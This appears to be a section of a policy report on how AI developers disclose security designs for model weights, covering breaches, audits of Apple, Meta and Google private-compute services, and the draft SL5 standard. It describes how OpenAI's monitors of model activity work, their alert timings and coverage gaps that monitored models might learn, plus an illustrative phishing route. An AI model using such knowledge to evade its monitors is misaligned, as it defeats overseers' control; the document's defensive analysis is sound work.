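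Details that are harmless alone can also help attackers when combined. A product name, a version number and the date of the last update together point to a list of known flaws. After checking each part of the draft, the writer therefore has to reread the whole alongside whatever the company has already published. The writer also has to check the file for hidden data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Host Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US research organisation MITRE, notes that such data in a company's PDFs and images can reveal which software made them.

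### From aims to unfixed flaws

The risk of publishing a detail rises roughly in this order:

| Kind of detail | Example | What an attacker gains | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop outsiders from copying unreleased weights | Almost nothing | Public |
| Type of control | Multi-party approval | A rough idea of the obstacles | Public |
| Product name | The brand of the login service | A shorter search for known flaws, and material for fake emails | Public, without version numbers, if other developers would use it |
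| Numerical setting | The number of approvers, or an alarm threshold | Little from a fixed rule, a lot from a threshold | Public for fixed rules, vetted reviewers for thresholds |
| Detection rule | The behaviour that triggers an alert | A way to avoid the alert | Vetted reviewers |
| Known exception | A cluster exempt from egress control | A route around the control | Vetted reviewers, with only the number made public |
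| Unfixed flaw | A bug that still needs a patch | A way in | The people who fix it |

Publishing a goal with a deadline can help attackers by revealing what is missing today. Anthropic's goal of having central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 implies that its records were incomplete when it set the goal, and an insider planning a theft could infer this. But the goal doesn't reveal where the gaps are, so it adds little to what a careful employee already knows.

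A flaw is much safer to publish once the developer has fixed it. When OpenAI announced wider monitoring coverage in August 2026, it disclosed that its monitoring had previously left out some training runs and other work in which models used tools. Attackers can no longer exploit the old gap, and readers learn that an earlier assurance about monitoring might have covered less than they assumed.

### Sorting OpenAI's June 2024 post

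OpenAI's account of its research clusters is a good test of the four questions because OpenAI named several products and said it had left one thing out. The answers below are judgements, and someone inside the company might answer differently.

| Detail | Cheap to learn elsewhere? | Work it saves | Does the control work once known? | Who needs it? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure as the cloud provider (named) | Yes | Little | Yes | Other labs, customers | Publish |
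| Entra ID as the identity service (named) | Probably | Some, when building a fake login page | Yes | Other labs | Publish |
| gVisor as the container runtime for some tasks (named) | Not easily | Some, when searching for flaws | Yes, unless gVisor has an unpatched flaw | Other labs | Publish without the version |
| AccessManager, an internal tool (named) | Yes, now | A little, when writing a fake email | Yes | Nobody outside | Describe it without the name |
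| Nine contributors (named) | Often | Some, when choosing whom to deceive | Not a control | Nobody outside | Name only those who want credit |
| Number of approvers for access to weights (omitted) | No | Little | Yes | Public | Publish |
| Destinations on the egress allowlist (omitted) | No | A lot | Partly | Vetted reviewers | Withhold |
| Exceptions to the rules (admitted, without details) | No | A lot | No | Vetted reviewers | Publish only the number |
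| Detection ("intentionally withheld") | No | A lot | Often not | Vetted reviewers | Withhold |

OpenAI's choices about what to withhold were roughly right. It left out the details that would help an intruder most, and most of the products it named are ones another lab could use. Naming the internal tool and the contributors didn't help outside readers, though crediting staff is a reasonable courtesy and may help with recruiting. Omitting the number of approvers protected very little and made the approval rule harder to judge.

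OpenAI announced only one omission, detection. It left out other details without saying so, and a reader can't tell whether it considered the number of approvers a secret or didn't think to include it. Announcing an omission has almost no downside, and it gives a reviewer something specific to ask about.

By August 2026 OpenAI had changed which details it withheld. Its account of the pauses in training that month named no security products but described its detection system in some detail. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses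 about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

The time limits could help an intruder plan, since an attack that finishes within an hour might be over before anyone pauses it. But the description doesn't reveal what the detectors treat as suspicious, so it offers no way to avoid the alert. Publishing the limits seems a fair exchange, because outsiders can compare the two figures with OpenAI's performance in any later incident.

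Describing what the monitoring covers is riskier, because it can also reveal what isn't covered. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all use with tools. Everyday use of Sol with tools therefore falls outside the stated requirement, although OpenAI may monitor it anyway. OpenAI's own models, which the monitoring is partly meant to catch, may eventually learn this too, because models train on public text. A developer could avoid the problem by waiting to publish until coverage is complete, but readers would then learn about the gap later.

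### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

In the note on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic gives two reasons for redaction: protecting intellectual property and keeping its "current protections" secret. It introduces them with the word "including", so there may be others. Keeping current protections secret makes sense because a description of today's defences usually helps an intruder more than a plan for next year does. Intellectual property has more to do with competitors than with intruders, and a company could cite it to hide something that is merely embarrassing. Anthropic doesn't say in the note how many redactions there are or which reason applies to each.

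Anthropic has stricter redaction rules for its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are published every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among the reasons for a redaction. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". These promises don't cover the Roadmap, which the policy only requires Anthropic to publish "in redacted form".

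The policy also lets outsiders judge the redactions. An external reviewer receives a version of the Risk Report from which Anthropic has removed only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic rules out removing something from the reviewer's copy merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on four matters:

- the general nature and scope of the redactions
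- whether Anthropic's public reasons for them are convincing
- whether they strike a reasonable balance with society's interest in transparency
- whether any hidden passage bears on the reviewer's main disagreements with the report

The last of these is especially useful to the public because it shows whether the withheld text could change a reader's mind about the risk. The reviewer can't repeat the withheld text or disclose confidential facts such as a model's size or cost.

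Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach that threshold as soon as early 2027. Until they do, a review is voluntary unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object.

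These rules explain why Anthropic may withhold information more clearly than when it should publish. None of the four reasons requires Anthropic to consider whether attackers can already find the information or whether a control would still work if disclosed. The reviewer's judgement about balance comes closest to filling this gap, but it comes after Anthropic has decided what to withhold. US state laws that let developers redact their safety frameworks have a similar gap.

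### Do product names help attackers?

Product names are the most disputed kind of detail, because they help other developers and attackers in similar ways. The argument for withholding them is that attackers use such details to choose targets. According to MITRE ATT&CK, attackers collect the types and versions of a company's software and compare them with public lists of known flaws. They also look for signs of defensive tools, such as antivirus software. The hacking group Sandworm collected a list of computers that used particular software to help it choose targets. It also studied software code to prepare attacks through suppliers, most notably the destructive NotPetya attack in 2017.

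A developer that names the software it uses saves attackers some research and removes their doubts about what it runs. This helps attackers more as attacks get faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. If someone announces a flaw in gVisor, an attacker who already knows that OpenAI uses it can start work at once.

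Employees' names also make phishing more convincing. Attackers can work out email addresses from them, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information*. MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Victim-Owned Websites* (2020) describes attackers who gather staff details from a company's own pages. One group, Silent Librarian, copied branding and source code from its victims' websites to build fake ones.

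OpenAI's single-page post contains all the material for a phishing attack. An attacker could email one of the nine contributors, warn that an AccessManager permission was about to expire, and link to a fake Entra ID login page. The email would be believable because OpenAI disclosed that permissions for sensitive resources expire.

The usual reply is that attackers can find most of these details anyway. OpenAI's undated job advert *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* names its "Access Manager" tool and describes the company's plans for it. Another OpenAI advert, *Security Reliability Engineer*, lists Microsoft Entra, Azure, Kubernetes and several other products. Suppliers also reveal which products a company uses, as when Ory, which makes login software, advertises OpenAI as a customer in its blog post *Fortifying the Front Line*. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Network Information*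 (2020) explains that Microsoft's public endpoints, the addresses that other programs can query, may also expose details of the domains of companies that use its cloud services.

The same applies to companies other than OpenAI. The security firm IOActive looked at tens of job adverts from various companies and found that more than 40% revealed relatively sensitive information, such as the exact version of a program. The sample was small, but it suggests that attackers can often get such details from a company's careers page instead of its engineering blog.

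The reply works well for Azure, Entra ID and Kubernetes, but less well for gVisor. Neither of OpenAI's adverts mentions gVisor, and visitors to the login page can't see it because it runs inside the research clusters. The adverts are also undated, so they don't prove that the other names were public before June 2024. And a list of products doesn't show where each one is used, whereas OpenAI's post connected them to the environment that holds unreleased weights. An attacker would most want to confirm that connection.

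Leaks elsewhere are also a poor reason to stop checking, because some come from the company's own job adverts. OpenAI's advert for the engineering manager lists a duty to "replace broad standing privilege" with narrower access, which implies that some accounts still had wide permanent permissions when OpenAI wrote it. This is more useful to an attacker than a name, because they could reasonably conclude that stealing the right employee's login was worth the trouble. A developer should therefore check adverts against the same four questions as its technical posts. MITRE gives similarly broad advice that companies should limit how much sensitive data they expose, since they can't prevent this kind of research.

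Naming a widely used product seems like a small risk, and one worth taking when other labs would build with that product. The risk grows when the writer also gives the version number, names the person who runs the system, or specifies exactly where the product protects the weights.

### Evidence from reported breaches

None of the published designs could have helped the hacker who stole information from OpenAI in 2023, because the theft happened before they were published. The hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed it, according to Carrier Management (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. OpenAI told its staff about the theft in April 2023, three months before Anthropic published its first proposal and 14 months before OpenAI described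 its research clusters.

Developers had published security designs by April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies could test it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They could use the model, but the reports don't suggest that they copied its weights.

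The group got in because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Fortune (2026) reported, and because the group guessed the model's web address. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* attributes the guess to familiarity with the addresses of Anthropic's other models. Claw Times, a less established outlet, cites Fortune in attributing it to a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters that the access ran through a supplier's environment and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

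Neither explanation involves a published security design. The address also illustrates the third question, because a predictable address protects nothing once somebody guesses it. Leaving it out of a document would have been a poor substitute for checking more carefully who was using the contractor's access. Anthropic had made other accidental disclosures a month earlier. *Closing the AI Security Gap* records that a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos in March, and that the company then exposed the source code of Claude Code.

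A test in October 2026 bears more directly on whether to withhold product names. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under a programme that permits such research. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found a way into some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in that time. They got in through other companies' business software. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also says that nobody reached source code or model weights, and it accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing all its testing.

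If Anthropic's account is right, knowing which outside products a company uses can help an attacker more than days of work on the company's own code, which is a reason to withhold the products' names. But the agents found their route within hours, and there is no claim in any of the reports that a security publication helped them find it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*, attributed the problem to how Anthropic managed its suppliers and thought it could have done better. His comments appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story.

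Anthropic turned off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. When the story broke, Chowdhary reported that nobody had named the supplier or the flaws. Withholding those details was clearly right while the flaws were unfixed, because many other companies used the same software. It is less justified once every customer has the fix.

Cathedral's agents also reached meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models, much as the hacker in 2023 had reached OpenAI's forum. Staff discuss problems candidly there, and may mention the exceptions and weak spots that the company removed from its public documents. Withholding a detail from the public therefore doesn't protect it from an intruder who can read the company's internal messages.

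### Attacks that stay unreported

These cases don't show that publishing a design is safe. None involved access to model weights, so they aren't evidence of whether describing the controls on weights would help someone steal them. Even if OpenAI's post had made a successful theft slightly more likely, the effect wouldn't be detectable from so few unrelated incidents.

The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. OpenAI kept the 2023 theft from the public for more than a year, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reported, and outsiders learned of it only because people who knew of it spoke to *The New York Times*. Readers of OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters could not have known about the theft. The Mythos group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, and Cathedral reported its own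 findings, but a foreign intelligence agency would not reveal its access in either way.

A company that detects a break-in may never learn whether the intruder had read its publications. MITRE warns that reconnaissance often happens where the target can't see it, and that searching for it produces many false alarms. An attacker who reads a security post looks the same in the server's records as a student or a job applicant.

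Before publishing, a developer can get better evidence of whether a draft would help attackers. It could give the draft to one team of professional testers and only public information to an equally skilled team, then compare how quickly each finds a workable route to a mock set of weights. Testers from outside the company would be best, since employees already know too much. One trial would prove little, but if the team with the draft kept returning to the same sentence, the developer would know to cut it.

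## Letting outsiders verify a published design

A published design doesn't prove that the company runs the system it describes. Apple, Meta and Google have tried to let outsiders check their descriptions of cloud services that run AI models on people's private data. Their methods suit that purpose well but transfer poorly to protecting model weights.

### From source code to the running server

A company could publish source code for its server software but run a program built from different code, and researchers who reviewed only the published code would not notice. A reproducible build rules this out, because anyone who builds the program from the published source gets an identical copy, with the same fingerprint as the company's. Without reproducible builds, researchers have to take the finished program apart to learn what it does, which is much slower.

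The company could also install a different program on its servers. Attestation would reveal this, but only if someone compares the signed fingerprint with a list of approved ones. A company that controlled the list could quietly approve a special version for spying on one customer. A public log makes this hard to hide, because the company has to enter every approved fingerprint in a list that everyone can see and nobody can edit without leaving evidence.

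The user's device can then check the log and refuse to send anything to a server whose software isn't in it. Approved software can still have flaws, so companies also hire auditors and pay bounties to people who find them.

### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request from a phone goes through these steps:

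1. The phone prepares a request containing the user's prompt, the model it wants and some settings.
2. It contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. A single-use credential proves that the request is valid without linking it to a person.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, suggests a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person towards a compromised server.
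4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It rejects any server whose software fingerprint doesn't match an entry in the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
6. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, either of which could have exposed the prompt to its staff.

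If an intruder put altered software on a server, phones would refuse to use that server. Apple could get around the check by adding the altered version to the log, but that would leave permanent evidence. The company has also promised to publish the software behind every entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out before then. Until it does, a phone may trust software that no outsider has examined. The log therefore works partly as a deterrent, since a company that cheats is likely to be caught later.

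Apple publishes the finished programs but only some of the security-critical source code. It also provides a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports bounties of $50,000 to $1 million. Users still have to trust the phone to carry out the checks, and Apple also writes the phone's software. Researchers can inspect that software, but hardly any users could.

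### How Meta's and Google's services differ

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a similar service on 29 April 2025. Private Processing lets people ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording without giving Meta access to the messages. The fullest account is Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last revised on 20 October 2026. Meta sets out the bounties on a separate page, *WhatsApp Private Processing*. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which its technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes.

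| | Apple | Meta | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user's device checks | The server's software is in the public log | The server's attestation, and a signature from Cloudflare on the software's fingerprint | The server can use a key that Google releases only to approved software |
| What outsiders can inspect | All production programs and some source code | Programs, for eligible researchers | Fingerprints of programs |
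| Bounty | $50,000 to $1 million | Up to $50,000 | Planned |

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps Meta's log and signs and dates each entry. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that the log does not use a Merkle tree, a structure that would let anyone check mathematically whether the log's keeper had removed or changed an entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

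Meta also keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) private, but logs their fingerprints. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record what their phone sent and the attestation it received. A researcher could use a report to check a real connection instead of a demonstration.

Even a service that passes every check may send some data outside the verified system. When Meta's model needs current information, it can send up to five web searches per prompt, of up to 100 characters each, to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form. Users can see these searches and turn them off. A phone's successful check of the TEE doesn't cover the searches, so a published design has to make clear where the verified part ends.

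Google's design gives the user's device less to check, because Google's central systems examine a server's attestation and decide whether the server may use the key that phones trust. In its 2025 brief, Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations. Until then, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify whether someone had compromised the service, according to an audit by the security firm NCC Group, summarised in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025).

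The auditors thought Google had protected users well against rogue employees. User data could still reach outsiders if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to expose it. They considered this risk unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data, and a chip's designer can build in a way to leak data. Apple also designs its own chips, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### What the auditors found

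Trail of Bits and NCC Group audited Meta's service before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports Trail of Bits' findings, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's. The table gives the totals from the two audit reports.

| Audit | Effort | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Outcome |
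|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, on Meta | 12 engineer-weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues, on Meta | 115 person-days | 0 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Anderson and colleagues, on Google | 100 person-days | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | All 11 reported to Google, with no fixes confirmed |

Google said it was working on the findings. Two of the three medium-severity findings could let an attacker overload the service. The third could let an attacker identify users by matching the times of their requests, which Google considered difficult because so many people use the service at once.

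Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how several of the worst flaws in Meta's service would have let a server pass attestation when it shouldn't. In one case, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider could have added a setting that made the server run hostile code, and the fingerprint would still have been correct. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

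In another case, attestations weren't tied to particular connections. An attacker who broke into a TEE just once could have copied its attestation and keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere, and WhatsApp would have kept trusting it. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the user's phone in each attestation.

A summary of the design would not have revealed either flaw, because the sentence "the phone verifies the server's attestation" was true before and after the repairs.

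The two firms rated similar problems differently. Both found that WhatsApp didn't properly check which security updates a server's firmware had. Hess and colleagues rated the problem high, and Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low. Both also reported settings that the fingerprint didn't cover, apparently in the same file. Hess and colleagues saw a way to run malicious code and rated the risk high, while Bakos Lang and colleagues were concerned about undetected changes to network addresses and rated it low.

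Google's lack of high-severity findings therefore doesn't show that its service was safer than Meta's. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two Meta audits, but that total includes the shared ones twice. A summary can also mislead about what a company has fixed. Hess and colleagues write in their summary that a flaw in how Meta fingerprinted groups of files was resolved, but their appendix lists it as unresolved.

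By the end of the Trail of Bits review, Meta had fully resolved six of the eight high-severity findings. The two it had only partly resolved both limit what outsiders can verify:

- WhatsApp had accepted attestations without confirming that they came from Meta's own machines. An attacker who had extracted the keys from a processor elsewhere might have been able to use them. Meta now publishes fingerprints of its processors' certificates, but outsiders can't confirm that the processors are sound.
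- Researchers couldn't rebuild the server software from source and get the same fingerprint. Meta made more of the source available and said it was working towards reproducible builds. NCC Group's auditors also called for open-source code and reproducible builds throughout.

Apple has tried to address the hardware problem for servers it uses in Google's cloud. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software. A key stolen from one supplier's processor should therefore not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

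### Did publication bring the flaws to light?

These audits are the best evidence on whether publishing a design exposes flaws before attackers exploit them, but they support paid audits more than publication. Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's service in February 2025, two months before Meta described it publicly. Its consultants had the source code and working servers to test. Someone who had only read the white paper could hardly have found the settings file. NCC Group's auditors also had inside access, and they finished testing Google's service before Google published its brief.

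The plan to publish may still have helped. Meta had decided that outsiders should be able to verify the service, so Hess and colleagues examined whether they could. Their examination produced several findings about the log, including that WhatsApp would accept approved software of the wrong type. The auditors might not have looked for this in a system that Meta meant to keep private.

A flaw that outsiders found later is better evidence for publishing designs. In July 2026, more than a year after Trail of Bits checked Meta's main repairs, SC Media reported the TU Dresden research on attested TLS, and its findings applied to Meta's service. The researchers were studying a protocol that several companies use, so Meta's publications may not have led them to the flaw. But when the public knows which protocol a service uses, outsiders can much more easily work out whether a new attack applies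 to it.

The cases provide even less evidence about attackers. The auditors found most of the flaws before anyone could have used them against the public, so no one can know whether an attacker would have found them first. There is also no similar service with a secret design to compare. A better test would be to count the flaws that bounty hunters find in Apple's published programs and check how many Apple's staff had missed.

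### Why weights are harder to verify

The data that Private Cloud Compute users want to protect starts out on their phones, which can check a server's proof and keep the data if the proof fails. Model weights start out on machines the developer owns or rents. The public has an interest in preventing their theft, but it has nothing to withhold from a cluster that fails a check.

A user also needs to verify only the server that will receive the request. The company may run a thousand other servers badly, but the request never reaches them. Protecting model weights, however, depends on securing every copy, including those in research clusters and backups. Attestation can show what a known machine is running, but it can't show that no other machine has a copy of the weights.

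Even a single research cluster would be hard to verify. Apple's servers run a fixed set of programs and can't load new code while running, but researchers change their code all the time, so a public log would need an entry for almost every experiment. Publishing the programs themselves would reveal the algorithmic secrets the developer is trying to protect.

The method does help a developer that runs its model in another company's cloud. The developer's key management system can withhold the decryption key unless the cloud servers provide a valid attestation, much as a phone withholds a prompt from a server that fails the check. Here the developer is the outsider checking the cloud company. The public still can't check the developer unless the developer gives an independent body some control, such as one of the keys needed to decrypt the weights.

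As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have launched a service like Apple's, in which customers' software can check the servers against a public log before sending a prompt. Such a service would give customers much better evidence about how the companies handle their data, but little about who can copy the weights.

### What can stand in for verification

Outsiders who can't check a design themselves have to rely on people the developer lets in. These may be specialists hired to try to break in, which is called a penetration test. Testers who get in can show the route they took, which is clear evidence of a weakness. A failed attempt shows only that a particular team didn't get in with the time and access it had. To judge a test like the one OpenAI commissioned on its research environment, readers would need to know the result, how long the test lasted, and whether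 the testers started with an employee's login.

An audit's scope matters as much as its result. Hess and colleagues assumed that Meta insiders might physically attack the servers, but they didn't try any physical attacks. In the Google audit, the consultants weren't allowed to examine crash records directly, so Google's staff showed them the records over a shared screen. The consultants also had to accept Google's word that only three programs handle raw user data. A frontier developer's research cluster would probably pose similar problems, since much of its software is also internal and unfamiliar to outsiders.

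An audit report that customers read under a confidentiality agreement, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, covers a longer period than a break-in attempt. It can show that staff followed a rule for months, such as removing access for people who leave. But the auditor tests the controls the company described, so weak controls can pass if the company applies them consistently.

Published audit summaries give readers less evidence, because they leave out the tests and their results. Apple has released one for Private Cloud Compute. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple prepares servers for the service. Each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. EY concluded that the controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. It gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme, and it didn't examine the physical security that three outside data-centre companies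 provide. A notice at the front says that only a few named groups may rely on the report.

The full audit reports on Meta's service are a better model for weight security. Each describes what the auditors could see, what they found, what Meta fixed, and Meta's reasons for leaving some problems unfixed. An AI developer could commission a similar report on its access controls and egress limits, then publish it once it had fixed the dangerous flaws. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Trail of Bits needed only 12 engineer-weeks for the original review. The developer would have to accept some embarrassment and would probably need to redact details of how it detects intruders.

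For details that have to stay secret, Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that Meta deposit its private models and prompts with a third party, so that someone could later prove what the service had been running. A developer could do the same with its list of exceptions, its access rules and the records of who approved each request for the weights. Outsiders would learn nothing from the deposit at first, but if someone stole the weights, investigators could compare it with what the company had told the public.

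## Turning published designs into shared standards

Auditors need more precise requirements than a blog post provides. Anthropic's account of two-party control, for example, explains how an employee gets access to model weights but doesn't specify which copies of the weights the rule covers, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether the company follows it. A standard settles such questions in advance and applies the same test to every company.

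### From a description to a requirement

To turn a company's account into a requirement, a standard-setter has to name the control, define the attacker, state a testable condition, and decide who supplies the evidence. The right-hand column below illustrates how this might work for two-party control.

| Step | Anthropic's 2025 account | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the control | An employee who needs the weights must get a second person's authorisation | Two people must consent before anyone reads, copies or moves unreleased weights, or changes this rule |
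| Define the attacker | None for this control, though ASL-3 as a whole excludes staff who can request the weights | One employee acting alone, or an outsider with that employee's login, but not two people who conspire |
| State a testable condition | None | No single account, including an administrator's, can get a readable copy from any place that stores the weights |
| Assign the evidence | None | The developer supplies a list of those places and a year of access logs, and an outside auditor tries to get in with one account |

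A company with one unprotected backup would fail this test. Who may approve a request also depends on which attackers the rule is meant to stop. Approval by any colleague can stop an outsider who has stolen one login, but if the rule must also stop a manager who pressures junior staff, the approver must come from another team.

The auditor should start with the storage system's logs, because someone who bypassed the approval system would leave no trace in its records. A small sample isn't enough. If 1% of accesses lacked a second approval, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have only a 26% chance of finding one. Checking about 300 would raise the chance to 95%. Software can check every access against the approval records, so a standard could reasonably require a full comparison.

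### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to write requirements of this kind. It covers the highest of RAND's five levels. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project that began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), dated March and updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

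The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for an organisation to fill in. According to NIST, anyone writing an overlay can select entries, modify them, fill in the blanks and add guidance. For instance, the catalogue's entry on dual authorisation requires two people to approve whichever actions the organisation chooses. The SL5 version steers that choice towards operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian.

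Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organisations already use the underlying catalogue and could adopt an overlay easily. This format also lets readers see only what SL5 adds. The draft is incomplete, and later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

The draft describes a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators, and a separate group of executives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the total at about 50, which may be an earlier count. The draft thanks 19 people by name, including four from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and two from Irregular, the firm that co-wrote the 2025 confidential inference paper. It notes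 that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

The attacker in the threat model is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. At that point, according to the paper, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from sales to customers.

The design starts with a network that has no outside connections, so a developer couldn't use it to serve the public over the internet. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", which are groups of machines that can read the model weights. Each enclave is in a single building. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

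A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave each enclave, and staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay under the cap, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because developers can't add these quickly. Chip makers have to design security features into a processor before they manufacture it, and shielded buildings and vetting programmes take a long time to set up. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, though the standard doesn't commit any lab to doing so.

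Even that schedule may be too slow. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the institute thinks SL5 will probably arrive after automated research unless something changes. Labs are also still far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

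The draft completes some of the four steps better than others. It names each control and defines the attacker, but often lets each lab set the testable condition. For instance, it requires a cap on outgoing data but gives no figure, and lists the threshold as an open question. Two labs with models of the same size could both comply while setting very different limits. The draft also requires labs to test whether data can get out, but lets them choose how often.

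### Where the controls came from

Most of the draft's main controls resemble something OpenAI or Anthropic had already published. The table's last column gives the most likely source of each.

| Control | What developers had published | What the SL5 draft requires | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Anthropic's 2023 proposal, then descriptions by both companies | Two people for critical operations, with a vetted custodian for weights | Government practice |
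| Limit on outgoing data | Anthropic's network-level limits, 2025 | A physical cap at the edge of each Weight Enclave | RAND |
| Approved software only | Anthropic's rule for staff devices | Only tested and signed code in Weight Enclaves | Government practice |
| Secure accelerators | OpenAI's 2024 proposal and the 2025 reference design | Chips that hold their own keys, attest to their state and block the host from their memory | OpenAI or RAND |
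| Isolated network | Anthropic's plan for a small prototype, 2026 | No outside connections | RAND and government practice |
| Staff vetting | OpenAI's brief mention of screening | Five levels of vetting and monitoring | Government practice |
| Shielded buildings | Almost nothing | Sealed rooms that block radio signals, with double-door entrances | Government practice |
| Screening of outside data | Anthropic's warning about poisoned code | A separate holding area until the data passes checks | Academic research |

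More of the standard comes from government practice than the table shows. Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance on suppliers. The building rules come from US standards for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The vetting form is based on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, although a company can use only sources legally open to it. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website about the same security level, likewise starts from Impact Level 6, then changes some selections and adds controls.

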